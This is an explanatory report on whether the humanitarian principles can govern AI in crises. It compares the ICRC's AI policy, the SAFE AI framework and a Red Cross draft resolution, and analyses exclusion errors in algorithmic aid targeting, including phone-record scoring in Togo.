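# Humanitarian neutrality and impartiality as rules of conduct for AI in crises

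## The humanitarian principles and the kinds of AI used in crises

The humanitarian principles are four rules that aid organisations say they follow in wars and disasters: humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence. They were written with human staff in mind, such as convoy drivers and clinic workers. Aid agencies now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose which households receive aid, to recognise refugees by fingerprint or iris, and to answer questions from people who have fled. There is no agreement on whether rules for organisations can apply to software at all, or on what the four principles would require of these systems.

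Suppose a woman has fled shelling with her two children and reached a town held by one of the warring armies. An aid agency runs a chatbot there that tells people where to find shelter, food and a doctor. After it gives her the address of the nearest clinic, she asks which side is to blame for the war. If the chatbot names one, the agency has in effect taken a public position, and a screenshot may reach the commander who decides whether the agency's trucks pass the next checkpoint. If the chatbot declines to answer, she may take that as a refusal to acknowledge what happened to her family. If it declines to answer her but blames one side when someone asks in another language, the inconsistency is worse for the agency than either answer alone, and the agency may not know about it.

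The principle of humanity is to prevent and relieve suffering wherever it occurs, with respect for the person. Impartiality means helping people according to need alone, the most urgent first, without discrimination. Neutrality means taking no side in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. Independence means being free to act apart from others' political, economic and military aims.

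Neutrality applies to the woman's second question and does not excuse a poor answer to the first. *It's all relative* (Sharpe, 2023), a legal history of the humanitarian principles, quotes Jean Pictet, the Red Cross official who did most to formulate them. Pictet wrote that neutrality determines the Red Cross's attitude towards belligerents but "never determines its behaviour towards the human beings who suffer".

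### Where the principles come from

In 1859 Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, came upon the aftermath of the Battle of Solferino and organised local volunteers to care for the wounded of both armies. His book about it led to the founding of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 1863. The first Geneva Convention followed a year later and required care for wounded soldiers "to whatever nation they may belong". The ICRC first wrote a list of principles into its statutes in 1921, and by 1946 the wider Red Cross had seventeen. In a doctoral thesis of the mid-1950s, Pictet sorted these into seven fundamental principles and ten organisational ones. After some redrafting, the Red Cross Movement (the ICRC, the national societies and their federation) proclaimed seven Fundamental Principles in Vienna in 1965: the four above, plus voluntary service, unity and universality.

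Impartiality combines a ban on discrimination with a duty to help in proportion to need. The historian Joël Glasman, whose account Sharpe relays, finds only the ban in the 1864 Convention and credits the duty to Pictet. The duty also helped the ICRC in a quarrel with the League of Red Cross Societies, the federation of the national societies, because those societies mostly helped their own nationals while the ICRC could claim to measure aid by distress alone. Computer rankings of needy households are supposed to serve this duty, which is about seventy years old. Its late origin and its usefulness to the ICRC, which promoted it, don't discredit it, but they help explain why people still dispute what impartiality requires.

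The United Nations adopted the principles in 1991. OCHA (2023), the UN's office for coordinating humanitarian affairs, traces them to the Red Cross, and Jan Eliasson, who was Sweden's ambassador to the UN at the time, told Sharpe that the drafters took them from there. Diplomats expected more civil wars after the Cold War, and the UN's aid to people displaced by the Gulf War had been uncoordinated, as OCHA recounts. General Assembly resolution 46/182, of 19 December 1991, therefore set up a new system of coordination and required humanitarian assistance to follow humanity, neutrality and impartiality. It left out independence, which then meant autonomy from states and was difficult to require of an organisation that states own and run. Resolution 58/114 added independence in the narrower sense that humanitarian objectives must stay separate from anyone else's political, economic or military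 objectives. Sharpe dates that resolution to December 2003, while OCHA dates it to 2004.

Other aid organisations adopted the principles through a Code of Conduct that the Red Cross and six non-governmental organisations (NGOs) finished in 1994. Nearly 900 organisations had signed it by July 2022. The Code's rule on neutrality is looser than the Red Cross's own. Signatories may not use aid to further a political or religious standpoint, but they may hold and voice one. Oxfam omits neutrality from its own list of principles, one sign of a long dispute over it.

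### Whom the principles bind

Aid organisations often present the principles as law. CDAC Network's *Message Library*, a set of model texts for informing people in crises, derives them from international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, does the same. Sharpe rejects this view, and the wording of the treaties supports Sharpe. The Geneva Conventions and their Protocols use the words "humanitarian" and "impartial" to describe the relief that parties to a conflict may not arbitrarily refuse. The treaties bind those parties and place no duty on an aid agency to be neutral or independent.

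Sharpe argues that a principle binds an organisation only through an instrument that already binds it. The Red Cross Movement is bound by its 1986 Statutes, and an NGO is bound, as a matter of internal governance, by its own charter or a code it has signed. Resolution 46/182 governs OCHA because it created the office that became OCHA. It also binds UNHCR, the World Food Programme and UNICEF through their governing arrangements. It does not bind states or specialised agencies such as the Food and Agriculture Organization, which are separate international bodies.

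That list does not include companies that train language models, so such a company owes nothing under the principles unless it accepts them by contract or in its own policy. An agency that deploys the company's model keeps whatever obligations it had before. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a party may not arbitrarily withhold consent from relief that is humanitarian and impartial, so a chatbot that served two populations unequally could also give a hostile party an argument for refusing the agency's relief.

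### Four kinds of system

Scoring models turn data about a household or a place into a number, and an aid agency ranks by that number or sets a cut-off. A common example is the proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from traits easier to observe than income, such as the material of its roof. Places can get scores too. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) describes how Disha, a UN initiative whose partners include Google and McKinsey, uses AI to assess building damage from satellite images and to spot mass movements of people from anonymised mobile phone data.

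Biometric matching compares a fingerprint, iris or face with records that an agency took at registration. The software converts each image to a string of numbers, measures how similar two strings are, and reports a match if the similarity is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer people are mistaken for someone else, but more are turned away despite being who they say they are.

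Language models are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions and follow written instructions. The chatbot in the invented case is one. UNHCR's new Legal Virtual AI Assistant, which Geo News also describes, does similar work for lawyers who represent refugees, helping them find out what rights a given country's law provides.

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching, sending messages or changing records. With access to the agency's database, the chatbot could book the woman a bed, or close her file by mistake before any staff had read the conversation. Engineers of aid equipment already have to decide how much to automate. The World Food Programme is preparing to test an all-terrain truck that a driver can steer remotely, with AI helping to process the data. Armin Wedler of the German Aerospace Centre, who coordinates the project, told AFP that full autonomy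 was possible but that a human had to stay in the loop, partly because desperate crowds sometimes swarm aid trucks.

Nobody writes a language model's answers in advance. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The model picks up facts and languages this way, along with any slant in the collection. If most of the writing about a war comes from one side's newspapers, the model's answers will tend to reflect that. In a later round of training, people or other models compare candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. A habit of declining political questions, or of giving both sides' views, usually comes from this round. Finally, an organisation gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before any user writes to it. The aid agency might use the system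 prompt to tell the chatbot not to assign responsibility for the war.

The agency normally controls only the system prompt and the choice of supplier. It adds its instruction to a model whose default behavior someone else trained, and the model may follow that instruction well in English but poorly in the woman's language.

### Three claims in one sentence

People who say that AI should be neutral and impartial may mean that the agency using it must keep to the principles, and that the chatbot is equipment, like a radio. They may instead mean that the system's results should follow need and give no side an advantage, whatever anyone intended. Or they may be talking about the model's own conduct, meaning that it should take no side and should treat similar questions the same way, whoever asks.

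The invented case can show the difference between an organisation's rules, a model's conduct and the effect of that conduct. Suppose the agency has a strict policy of neutrality and a careful system prompt, but the chatbot still blames one army when the question comes in a particular language. The organisation has kept to its rules, but the model's conduct has not been neutral. Now suppose a member of staff reads every reply before it goes out and deletes the sentence blaming the army. The model's conduct is as bad as before, but the woman never sees the sentence, so it does no harm.

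The chatbot can also take no side in its replies and still be partial in its effects. It might decline the question about blame in the same polite words for everyone, yet give accurate clinic addresses in one language and outdated ones in another. If the two languages divide roughly along the lines of the war, the wounded of one community reach a doctor later. Or every reply might be correct and even-handed while the agency passes the conversation logs to one government's army. No test of the chatbot's answers would reveal that, because the failure lies with the organisation.

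The three claims also need different evidence. Contracts, policies and data-sharing agreements are evidence about the organisation. Testing the claim about effects requires counting who received help and who needed it but did not. Conduct can be examined with a paired-prompt test, which puts the same question to a model twice with only the group, country or language changed. Only the claim about the organisation has an existing commitment behind it, because the principles bind organisations. Anyone who wants a model itself to be neutral has to argue for that separately. The conduct claim barely applies to a scoring model or a fingerprint matcher, which hold no conversations, so these have to be judged almost entirely on effects and on the organisation.

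### Need and funding in 2026

A shortage of money makes these questions urgent. On 7 December 2026 the UN and its partners asked for $37 billion to help 148 million people in 41 countries during 2027 (Global Issues, *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027*, 2026). The UN estimates that 234 million people need emergency assistance (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027*, 2026), so the plan leaves out about 86 million of them. In 2026 aid reached 95 million people, while 31 million in severe need went without.

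Reports differ on how much of the 2026 appeal donors have funded. Hürriyet Daily News gives 45 percent, and Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion as Ebola, El Niño fuel needs* (2026) gives about 71 percent. They may be measuring against different totals. The full appeal was for $33 billion, of which Humanitarian Action's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025), published by OCHA, prioritized $23 billion for 87 million people. Forty-five percent of the larger sum is about 65 percent of the smaller one, which would explain most of the difference. The funded share was lower than either figure in 2025, when Humanitarian Action recorded $15.98 billion received against requirements of $45.47 billion, or 35 percent. Humanitarian Action's *Under fire and under pressure* reports that the United States, traditionally the largest donor, cut its contribution from $11 billion in 2024 to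 $2.5 billion in 2025.

Planners responded by ranking whom to help first. According to Humanitarian Action, OCHA wrote of "excruciating decisions" and justified them by impartiality's call to reach the most urgent cases. An agency with enough aid for everyone can satisfy impartiality largely by not discriminating, but one with too little has to rank people by need. A scoring model is meant to do this quickly for millions of households. A family that the model wrongly places below the cutoff for aid is unlikely to find another agency with the money to help.

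## What aid organisations' own rules on AI require

Aid agencies that are short of money have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly, which worries the people who write the sector's rules on AI. The ICRC adopted a policy for its own staff in 2024. In May 2026 three organisations published SAFE AI, a framework funded by the British government that any aid agency may use. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement drafted a resolution on technology for its meeting in December 2026. All three texts invoke the humanitarian principles, but they differ considerably in what an agency must do before it starts using an AI system.

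### The ICRC's policy of 2024

The ICRC's AI policy, which came five years after its biometrics policy, applies to all use of AI within the organisation. In a 2025 speech, the ICRC said that humans must always stay in control of decisions that affect people's lives, rights and dignity. The Living Library's *Building a Responsible Humanitarian Approach* reprints part of the policy's preface. There the ICRC says the policy is meant to help staff learn about AI and explore its humanitarian potential safely, but concedes that it "cannot possibly address all the questions and challenges" to come.

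Pierrick Devidal, a senior policy adviser at the ICRC, described on the organisation's blog how it developed its AI policy. The ICRC first mapped the AI it already used and found it in many areas, from information management to logistics. Some staff had advanced expertise, while others could not see the basic risks. Staff also disagreed about whether to move faster or opt out. The drafters turned to the humanitarian principles partly because they gave colleagues who disagreed about AI a shared starting point.

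As Devidal explains the policy, staff start from a humanitarian problem and then ask whether AI can help with it ethically and safely. They should use AI only where it makes a tangible difference to affected people or to the ICRC's ability to protect and assist them. They should avoid it where it weakens the ICRC's ability to be physically present and deal with people directly, and not use it at all where there are no effective safeguards. Before deciding, they must consider the system's purpose, its effects on people and the data it relies on. They must also be able to explain, at a minimum, when, why and how they use it. Devidal calls this a litmus test, meaning that staff who can't explain their use of a system should probably not use it.

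These conditions are demanding if the ICRC applies them as written. The chatbot in the town held by one army makes a tangible difference if new arrivals find the clinic sooner. But if the agency uses it to replace the two people who sat at a desk by the bus station, nobody is there to notice that one of the woman's children has a fever. The chatbot could meet the first condition and fail the second, and staff would have to weigh one against the other.

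Under the ICRC's policy, qualified professionals should regularly review an AI system once it is running. People who cannot or do not want to rely on AI should have another way to get the same service, and there should be a working process for complaints and remedies. The ICRC's Digital Governance Board oversees compliance. Outside experts helped draft the policy, but Devidal calls it "aspirational" and describes no outside body that could check the Board's judgement.

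Neutrality and independence were put at the centre because, in Devidal's view, AI is political and lends itself to military as well as civilian purposes. Devidal thinks many people wrongly regard technologies as "just tools" and assume that AI will do good as long as the organisation using it means to. Whether an agency uses AI, for what, and with whom affects how communities, governments and parties to a conflict see the agency. Its access and security depend on those perceptions.

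This argument mixes the claim that technologies carry values of their own with the claim that an armed group may distrust an agency whose software comes from a company that also works for the opposing army. The second claim does not depend on the first, since a commander who thinks software is just a tool can still object to the supplier. The case for neutrality therefore holds even for readers who find the idea of non-neutral technology vague. But it concerns suppliers and perceptions, so staff cannot use it to decide what a chatbot should answer when someone asks who started the war.

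### Deciding by principle before buying

Devidal's article *Lost in digital translation* (2024) argues more broadly that agencies should choose digital technologies according to the humanitarian principles, rather than invoke the principles afterwards to justify or repair a choice already made. Digital tools let agencies deliver aid more cheaply and reach people across borders, but they also expose personal data to anyone who might use it to persecute its owners, and they can make aid more opaque. Applying the principles from the start could help agencies reverse counterproductive practices and reduce the harm that technology does to people's safety and dignity.

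The order matters because an agency that asks too late whether a party to the conflict might object to its supplier may have to pay to switch in the middle of an emergency. Once it has signed a contract for a cloud service, moved its files there and trained its staff, it will be tempted to conclude that no party would object. Devidal writes in the blog post that estimates of what AI will save also tend to look at the short term. They leave out the cost of experts, computing capacity, staff time and training, as well as the risk of being locked in to one supplier.

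The principles can be too general to settle a choice between two products. Humanity may favour the supplier whose translation works best in the local language, while neutrality favours the one with no military customers. The principles provide no way to weigh better translation against greater distrust. An agency still has to make that judgement, but if it does so before signing a contract, it can act on its decision with little difficulty.

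### The SAFE AI framework

*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of advice into a procedure. CDAC Network developed the framework with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and Humanitarian AI Advisory. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office funded it. Under its disclaimer, the framework creates no binding obligations and confers no certification, so the steps labelled "mandatory" are mandatory only for organisations that have chosen to follow it.

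The work a system requires depends on its risk tier. Tier 1 covers uses that are mainly internal, advisory and easy to reverse, such as summarising notes, and the process takes a day or two. Tier 2 covers systems that influence whom an agency helps first, with staff overseeing the decision, and the process takes one or two weeks. Tier 3 covers systems that directly affect people's access to assistance, protection or information, and the process has no fixed duration. A scoring model that staff consult would normally belong in Tier 2, but it would move to Tier 3 if its cut-off determined who gets aid. The chatbot belongs in Tier 3 because displaced people use it directly. An agency in doubt should apply the higher tier.

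The work then has four stages. In the first, problem definition, the agency has to state its problem in plain language without mentioning AI. In the invented town, the problem is that new arrivals do not know where to find a doctor. The agency discusses this with the people affected, considers whether a noticeboard or a telephone line would do, makes a named senior person responsible, and records its decision on whether to go ahead. During design, the team works out the consequences of an error, sets red lines, and chooses the type of system and where to host it. Development covers contracting, building and testing. The contract should give the agency a right to audit the system even after the contract ends. At deployment, the agency tells the community about the system, opens a channel for complaints and starts monitoring.

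An impact assessment at each decision point checks whether the conditions for moving on have been met. Systems in Tiers 2 and 3 also need technical assurance, a formal verification before launch. It ends with a sign-off, a named owner and a record of the system's performance at that point, so that staff can tell later if it gets worse. This can happen when a supplier updates the model or a mass displacement suddenly makes the data behind it obsolete. The people who build a system should not approve it, and before launch the agency needs an incident plan that covers what would make it suspend the system and how it would tell those affected.

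The agency records all of this in the Transparency Card, which it publishes and keeps up to date. The card's six sections cover the system's purpose, risks, data, testing, monitoring, oversight and past decisions. McElhinney and colleagues base the card on a right to know, under which people should be able to learn that automation is involved, understand how it shapes decisions about them, and contest those decisions. The card is also meant to let donors and communities compare agencies' systems, which they cannot do when the paperwork is private.

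The framework treats affected communities as participants throughout and reserves the fullest form of joint design for Tier 3. Its developers did fieldwork on participation in Kakuma refugee camp and the nearby Kalobeyei settlement in Kenya. They concluded that the risk of sham consultation comes from the unequal power between those who give aid and those who receive it, not from refugees knowing too little about AI. If this is correct, teaching refugees about AI will not solve the problem. The woman in the town depends for food on the same agency that wants her opinion of its chatbot, so she has good reason to be polite. McElhinney and colleagues therefore count a consultation as meaningful only if it has the resources to bring out dissent and can end in a decision not to use AI.

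They also list conditions under which an agency should pause, redesign or stop if it cannot mitigate the problem:

- Affected people have no accessible way to challenge the system or seek a remedy.
- Nobody is clearly accountable for the decisions it influences.
- It reuses old data in ways that people would not expect today.
- It weighs heavily on people who cannot opt out.
- It replaces human judgement where context and personal contact matter.
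- The main reason for adopting it is urgency, cost or a donor's wishes, without evidence of better outcomes.

Read strictly, this list would stop a large share of the AI now offered to aid agencies. Most people who need food aid cannot opt out of the system that allocates it, and after the funding cuts of 2025 cost is a motive nearly everywhere. Much therefore depends on the words "if it cannot mitigate the problem", and on who decides whether the agency has done so. For now the agency decides. The framework's developers plan an independent audit function for a second phase, which still needs investment, and they describe the present version as the foundation for assurance and "not assurance itself". They say this is not self-assessment because the standard comes from outside the agency. An outside standard does differ from one the agency writes itself, but the agency still judges its own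 work against it.

Donors could change this faster than auditors could. In the foreword, two UK Foreign Office officials ask other donors to align their expectations with SAFE AI. A donor could make the framework binding on every agency it funds by writing it into its grant agreements. According to Sharpe, the humanitarian principles themselves become binding on agencies in the same way.

### The Red Cross and Red Crescent draft resolution

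The Council of Delegates brings together all parts of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement to set common strategy. The programme for its meeting in Geneva on 3–4 December 2026 lists a resolution on technology among five proposed for adoption. The June text of that resolution, *Principled and accountable use of information and communication technologies in humanitarian action* (2026), is a "draft zero", the first full version put out for comment, and the adopted wording may differ.

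The draft covers all information and communication technology. Only one of its thirteen operative paragraphs names AI. In it, the Council "encourages" the Movement to champion human-centred AI with guardrails, but the draft does not specify the guardrails. Most of the other paragraphs call upon, urge or invite, and only one commits Red Cross organisations to anything. Under it, they would use design practices centred on community needs, build feedback mechanisms, and consult affected people when choosing a solution, "whether analogue or digital". This commitment is subject to each organisation's mandate, capacity and operational needs. The draft does not forbid any use of AI or name any check a system must pass before launch.

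Six months before the June draft, the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Humanitarian accountability of technology* (2025) suggested firmer measures: an advisory group with a monitoring mechanism, and continuous reporting, public where relevant, on how Red Cross organisations buy and use technology. The June draft replaces the monitoring mechanism with a working group that offers advice and reports on progress, and it drops public reporting. The earlier text also singled out generative AI, which produces text or images and includes language models, because it can reduce transparency and hide bias. The June draft refers only to AI and machine learning.

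One likely reason for the softer wording is that the Movement's members have very unequal resources. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center (GDPC), an American Red Cross centre that hosts the resolution's working group online, counts more than 200,000 local branches, many with little or no reliable connectivity. A standard that headquarters in Geneva could meet might be impossible for a branch with one laptop. But that is a weak reason not to monitor the members that run large AI systems. Small branches are also affected, as GDPC notes that AI often enters informally, through tools that staff adopt themselves or features that suppliers add to products already in use.

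A background document of the same title (2026), which accompanies the draft resolution but is not part of it, explains what the principles mean for technology. Humanity means that the Movement must respect people's dignity even when it deals with them through a screen. Impartiality calls for tools that help identify needs and deliver aid fairly to people with different needs and capacities. To protect its neutrality, the Movement should avoid even a perceived association with technology companies that contribute directly to armed conflict or favour particular political interests. Independence means choosing tools that suit its work, perhaps including open-source software, which gives it more control over its systems and data. The document recommends that the proposed working group report to the next Council of Delegates in 2028.

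### Principles with a test and principles without one

The text with the most authority behind it covers a single organisation, and the one with the most detailed procedure is voluntary.

| Text | Binding or advisory | Language models | Test before use | Remedy for affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC policy, as Devidal describes it | Internal rules for ICRC staff, with a board to oversee compliance | Covered as part of all AI use | Weighing of benefit, risks and safeguards; staff must be able to explain the use | Complaint and remedy process, plus an alternative to AI |
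| SAFE AI, by McElhinney and colleagues | Advisory, unless a donor or contract requires it | Covered, including staff use of commercial chatbots | Impact assessment for all tiers; technical assurance for Tiers 2 and 3 | A route to challenge and redress; no route is a ground for refusal |
| June 2026 draft resolution of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement | Mostly encouragement, with one qualified commitment | Not named; covered as AI | None named | Feedback mechanisms and "support for those impacted"; no complaint procedure |

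The texts agree on more than the table suggests. Each starts from people's needs rather than the technology, calls for consulting affected people, and allows that the best solution may not involve AI. Each also treats data protection as part of acting on principle. An agency that followed any of them would not buy a system just because a donor was excited about it. McElhinney and colleagues attribute most poorly identified AI problems in the sector to this practice.

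Devidal considers administrative uses of AI potentially low-risk, and SAFE AI puts most of them in Tier 1, where an agency completes only the first section of the impact assessment and a short version of the card. This makes sense if the danger is a wrong decision about a family, but less so if the danger is to the agency's neutrality. GDPC warns that even an office communication system can damage how people see an agency when its supplier has taken a public stance. An armed group that objects to a company will not care whether the agency uses the company's software for triage or for minutes of meetings. An agency that sorts its systems by their effect on recipients may therefore give the least scrutiny to a contract that could lead to it losing access.

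SAFE AI comes closest to giving each principle a test, because McElhinney and colleagues want teams to use the principles as "practical decision criteria". Their best test is for independence. They ask whether the agency keeps the authority to pause, modify or decommission a system, which someone can check by reading the contract and trying to switch the system off. For humanity, they ask what harm an error would do and how much human oversight is needed to protect dignity and wellbeing. These questions are harder, but a team can answer them with evidence.

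The rules contain nothing comparable for neutrality. Teams must recognise, justify and mitigate any real or perceived alignment with a party to the conflict, and the examples given are data sources, infrastructure and partnerships. The ICRC and the Red Cross drafters likewise treat neutrality mainly as a matter of suppliers and associations. An agency could work through all of these examples without asking its chatbot, in both local languages, which army is to blame. The draft resolution's only operative paragraph on neutral, impartial and independent technology calls decisions about it "complex" and lists considerations such as resource constraints, urgency and scalability, none of which would help anyone tell a neutral system from a partisan one.

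The guidance on impartiality is better, but it doesn't include a measure. SAFE AI teams have to consider whether language barriers, missing data, poor connectivity or proxy variables, like the roof material in a proxy means test, could give people unequal access to aid, and whether they could detect and correct the effect. These are the right questions, but the criterion sets no limit on exclusion error, the share of people in need whom a selection method leaves out. One agency could leave out a tenth of the households in need and another could leave out half, and both could record that they had considered the risk and set up monitoring. McElhinney and colleagues could fairly answer that no single limit suits both a slow drought and a sudden siege, and that teams should draw their own red lines. But they also want Transparency Cards to make systems comparable across agencies, which would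 require agencies to measure the same error in the same way.

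## Impartiality and the algorithmic targeting of aid

An agency that wanted to quantify impartiality would have to measure how well it avoids discrimination and how well it prioritizes the most urgent needs, which aid workers call proportionality. The ICRC's definition, reproduced in Humanitarian Practice Network's *Impartiality*, forbids discrimination on the basis of "nationality, race, religious beliefs, class or political opinions".

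In principle, the two demands are compatible. If half the families in one camp are starving and only a tenth in another, sending more food to the first camp is not discrimination, since need explains the difference. But agencies can't observe need directly. They estimate it from visits, surveys and records, and increasingly with formulas, and these estimates may be much more accurate for one group than for another. Equally hungry families then have unequal chances of getting aid, even though the agency used the same method to rank everyone by need.

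### Impartiality without algorithms

Aid agencies fall well short of perfect impartiality even without scoring models, so it would be unfair to compare the models with that ideal. In *Imperfect relief*, DuBois and Healy (2024) reviewed the literature and drew on their own experience at Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical aid organisation. They focused more on failures inside the agencies than on obstruction by states and armed groups or the insecurity that keeps staff away. They found that agencies need to pursue non-discrimination actively rather than passively and commit more strongly to proportionality. People in crises have little say, so the agencies decide who gets aid, what kind they get, and which needs count as humanitarian.

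A 2014 Médecins Sans Frontières report found that many agencies concentrated on the populations that were easiest to reach. A 2018 review of the whole sector found that agencies still seldom assessed how vulnerable different groups in a place were. Aid has been even less impartial between countries. DuBois and Healy contrast the response to Ukraine with the response to the Horn of Africa, and the response to Gaza with the response to Sudan, and call impartiality on a global scale "politically impossible".

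They also distinguish kinds of discrimination that people often confuse. Some is justified, as when clinics gave the first Covid vaccines to the elderly. Some is deliberate and harmful. A policy can also exclude a group unintentionally, and then it matters whether the agency should have foreseen it. Their example of a foreseeable failure is health advice given only in writing, which excludes people who can't read. Few people who build a targeting formula intend to exclude an ethnic group, so arguments about formulas are mostly about what the agency should have foreseen.

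Agencies rarely check whether they have followed humanitarian principles. The Humanitarian Practice Network points out that the sector's 429-page guide to evaluating humanitarian action defined the principles but did not explain how to evaluate whether anyone had followed them. A targeting formula at least leaves a list of the people it selected, which evaluators can compare with a survey of who was in need.

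### From a survey to a cut-off

A proxy means test begins with a survey of perhaps a few thousand households. Interviewers measure each household's spending, which is slow, and record traits that are quick to note, such as the type of roof, the number of children and whether there is a phone. A statistician then uses regression to find the weights that bring the weighted sum of the traits as close as possible to measured spending across the sample. Staff then collect only these traits from everyone who might receive aid, and a computer predicts each household's spending and ranks the households from poorest to richest. The agency works down the list until the money runs out, so the cut-off depends on the budget rather than on a definition of poverty.

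Suppose an aid program uses a formula that predicts a family's monthly spending per person as $40, plus $12 for a metal roof, plus $9 for a phone, minus $4 for each child. A family with a metal roof, no phone and three children has predicted spending of 40 + 12 − 12 = $40. A family with a thatched roof, a phone and one child has predicted spending of 40 + 9 − 4 = $45. If the budget covers only families with predicted spending up to $42, the first family gets aid and the second does not.

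If the woman who fled shelling with her two children is now staying with a cousin, she scores 40 + 12 + 9 − 8 = 53, far above the cut-off. But the roof is her cousin's, and the phone is nearly the last thing she owns. The weights are wrong for her, although they were right on average for the surveyed households, most of which owned their homes.

A machine-learning poverty score works in a similar way, but it replaces the short list of traits with a long list of measurements that already exist, such as phone companies' records of when a subscriber calls, for how long and through which tower. Researchers survey a sample of subscribers, match their answers to their phone records, and train a model to predict poverty from patterns of phone use. With so many measurements, some patterns will fit the sample by chance, so the researchers have to test the model on people it was not trained on. Then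 they score every subscriber, rank them and draw a cut-off, as before.

The change makes the score harder to explain. A clerk working by hand could tell the woman that the roof took 12 points off her score, but a phone subscriber's score combines hundreds of small patterns, so nobody can give the subscriber as simple a reason.

Both kinds of formula can be reasonably defended. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), which is hostile to them, quotes a World Bank report that calls the proxy means test "something of a Rorschach test for those who think about targeting". Officials in finance and planning ministries often like the test because it is replicable and makes patronage harder. A village chief can add a nephew to a handwritten list more easily than he can get him selected by a regression. Some communities find the formula mysterious, and some analysts object to its built-in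 statistical errors.

### Four hundred places for two settlements

Such a method can leave out people in need, and its exclusion error measures how often it does. Its inclusion error is the share of the people it selects who are not in the target group.

Suppose an agency has 400 places in a cash programme for 1,000 households, 400 of which are in severe need. Camp A has 600 households and Settlement B has 400, with 200 in severe need at each site. The agency runs its model, looks at the errors at each site, and considers moving 60 places from A to B.

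| | Model's selection | After moving 60 places |
|---|---|---|
| Places in A | 240 | 180 |
| Households in need selected in A | 170 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Exclusion error in A | 15% | 30% |
| Places in B | 160 | 220 |
| Households in need selected in B | 110 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Exclusion error in B | 45% | 35% |
| Exclusion error overall | 30% | 32.5% |

There are as many places as households in need, so for every household wrongly left out, one is wrongly let in. The overall inclusion error is therefore also 30 percent before the move and 32.5 percent after it.

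A third of households in A and half of those in B are in severe need, so a model that made no mistakes would have selected 200 households in each place. This model instead selects exactly 40 percent of households in each because it measures need badly, and a household in severe need in B is three times as likely to miss out as one in A. An auditor who compared selection rates would find nothing wrong, because equal rates look like non-discrimination.

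Moving the places narrows that gap but leaves ten more families in severe need without aid. The 60 places had been reaching 30 households in need in A. In B they reach only 20, because the model is poor at telling B's households apart.

The case for the original selection is that impartiality exists to relieve suffering, all 400 families are in severe need, and this selection includes 280 of them rather than 270. The case for the move is that the ICRC tells agencies to be guided by need alone, and a family in B has worse odds for a reason unrelated to its need. The second argument seems stronger if A and B divide along ethnic or religious lines, or along the lines of the war. The agency has now measured the gap, so it can no longer call the effect unforeseeable, and the overall error rate will not console the people of B. If the two places differ only in how recently staff registered them,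 the ten extra families may reasonably count for more than the gap.

Both arguments treat severe need as all or nothing, but impartiality also requires putting the most urgent cases first. If the 90 families whom the model misses in B include the worst off, that priority alone favours the move. Exclusion error can't show whether they do, because it counts a family that may not survive the week the same as one that will run short next month.

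The agency might do better to send staff to visit the doubtful cases in B, since better information would help B without taking 30 places from families in need in A. The visits would cost money that could have paid for places. But the agency will only consider them if it breaks its errors down by group, because a single overall figure makes the original selection look better.

### Phone records in Togo

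Measured error rates are much higher than these invented ones. The best-documented case is Novissi, an emergency cash programme that the government of Togo launched in April 2020. The government had no register of household incomes, so it first paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé, whom it identified by the occupations listed on the voter roll. Later that year it wanted to expand the programme to poor people in the countryside. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped to design the expansion and also evaluated it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

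The programme first used wealth estimates from satellite images to select the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. It then used a model to rank people within those cantons by their phone records. Aiken and colleagues had trained the model on a September 2020 phone survey, which collected enough information to compute a proxy means test for each respondent. There was money for 29 percent of people in the eligible areas, so the researchers calculated how many of the poorest 29 percent each method would have missed. In addition to evaluating this rural programme, they simulated a nationwide one using an earlier household survey.

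| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Novissi's original rule, informal workers | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test with a full register | Not measured | 37% |

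In the rural programme, the phone model performed better than any other method available to the government. It still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find, while a lottery would have missed 70 percent. The original rule for informal workers would have done worse than a lottery in rural areas, but the government had designed it for a different purpose, to help people whom the lockdown had put out of work.

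Nationwide, paying farm workers first would have targeted the poor slightly better than the phone model, and the rule is easy to understand. A proxy means test did better than both, but Togo had no register to run it on. Aiken and colleagues also warn that a perfectly calibrated test overstates the accuracy of real ones, which become less accurate every year.

The 53 percent error rate probably understates how many people went without aid. The researchers could not measure spending over the phone, so they judged the model against their own proxy means test, which captured about 48 percent of the variation in household consumption. They also counted only phone subscribers, so the error rate leaves out people without a phone, who could not be paid at all. Citing the same study, Nowak (2026) reports in *AllotNet*, a paper on a new allocation model, that 53 percent of women in Togo own a phone,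 compared with 79 percent of men.

Registration was another obstacle, and a better ranking could not have helped people who never applied. Applicants had to give a voter ID number, as *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) describes, and most refugees would not have one. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), which describes fieldwork in three Togolese villages, reports that 37.32 percent of eligible voters had registered in one canton and 0.83 percent in another.

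*Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) shows that the Togo phone model worked better in some regions than in others, and calls this unsurprising given how wealth and phone use vary across the country. Aiken and colleagues also found that precision fell by 10 to 14 percent when the model or the phone data were about 18 months out of date, which almost eliminated the advantage over choosing whole districts. During 18 months of war, people flee, lose their phones or share one among several families, and the patterns that used to indicate poverty may come to indicate something else.

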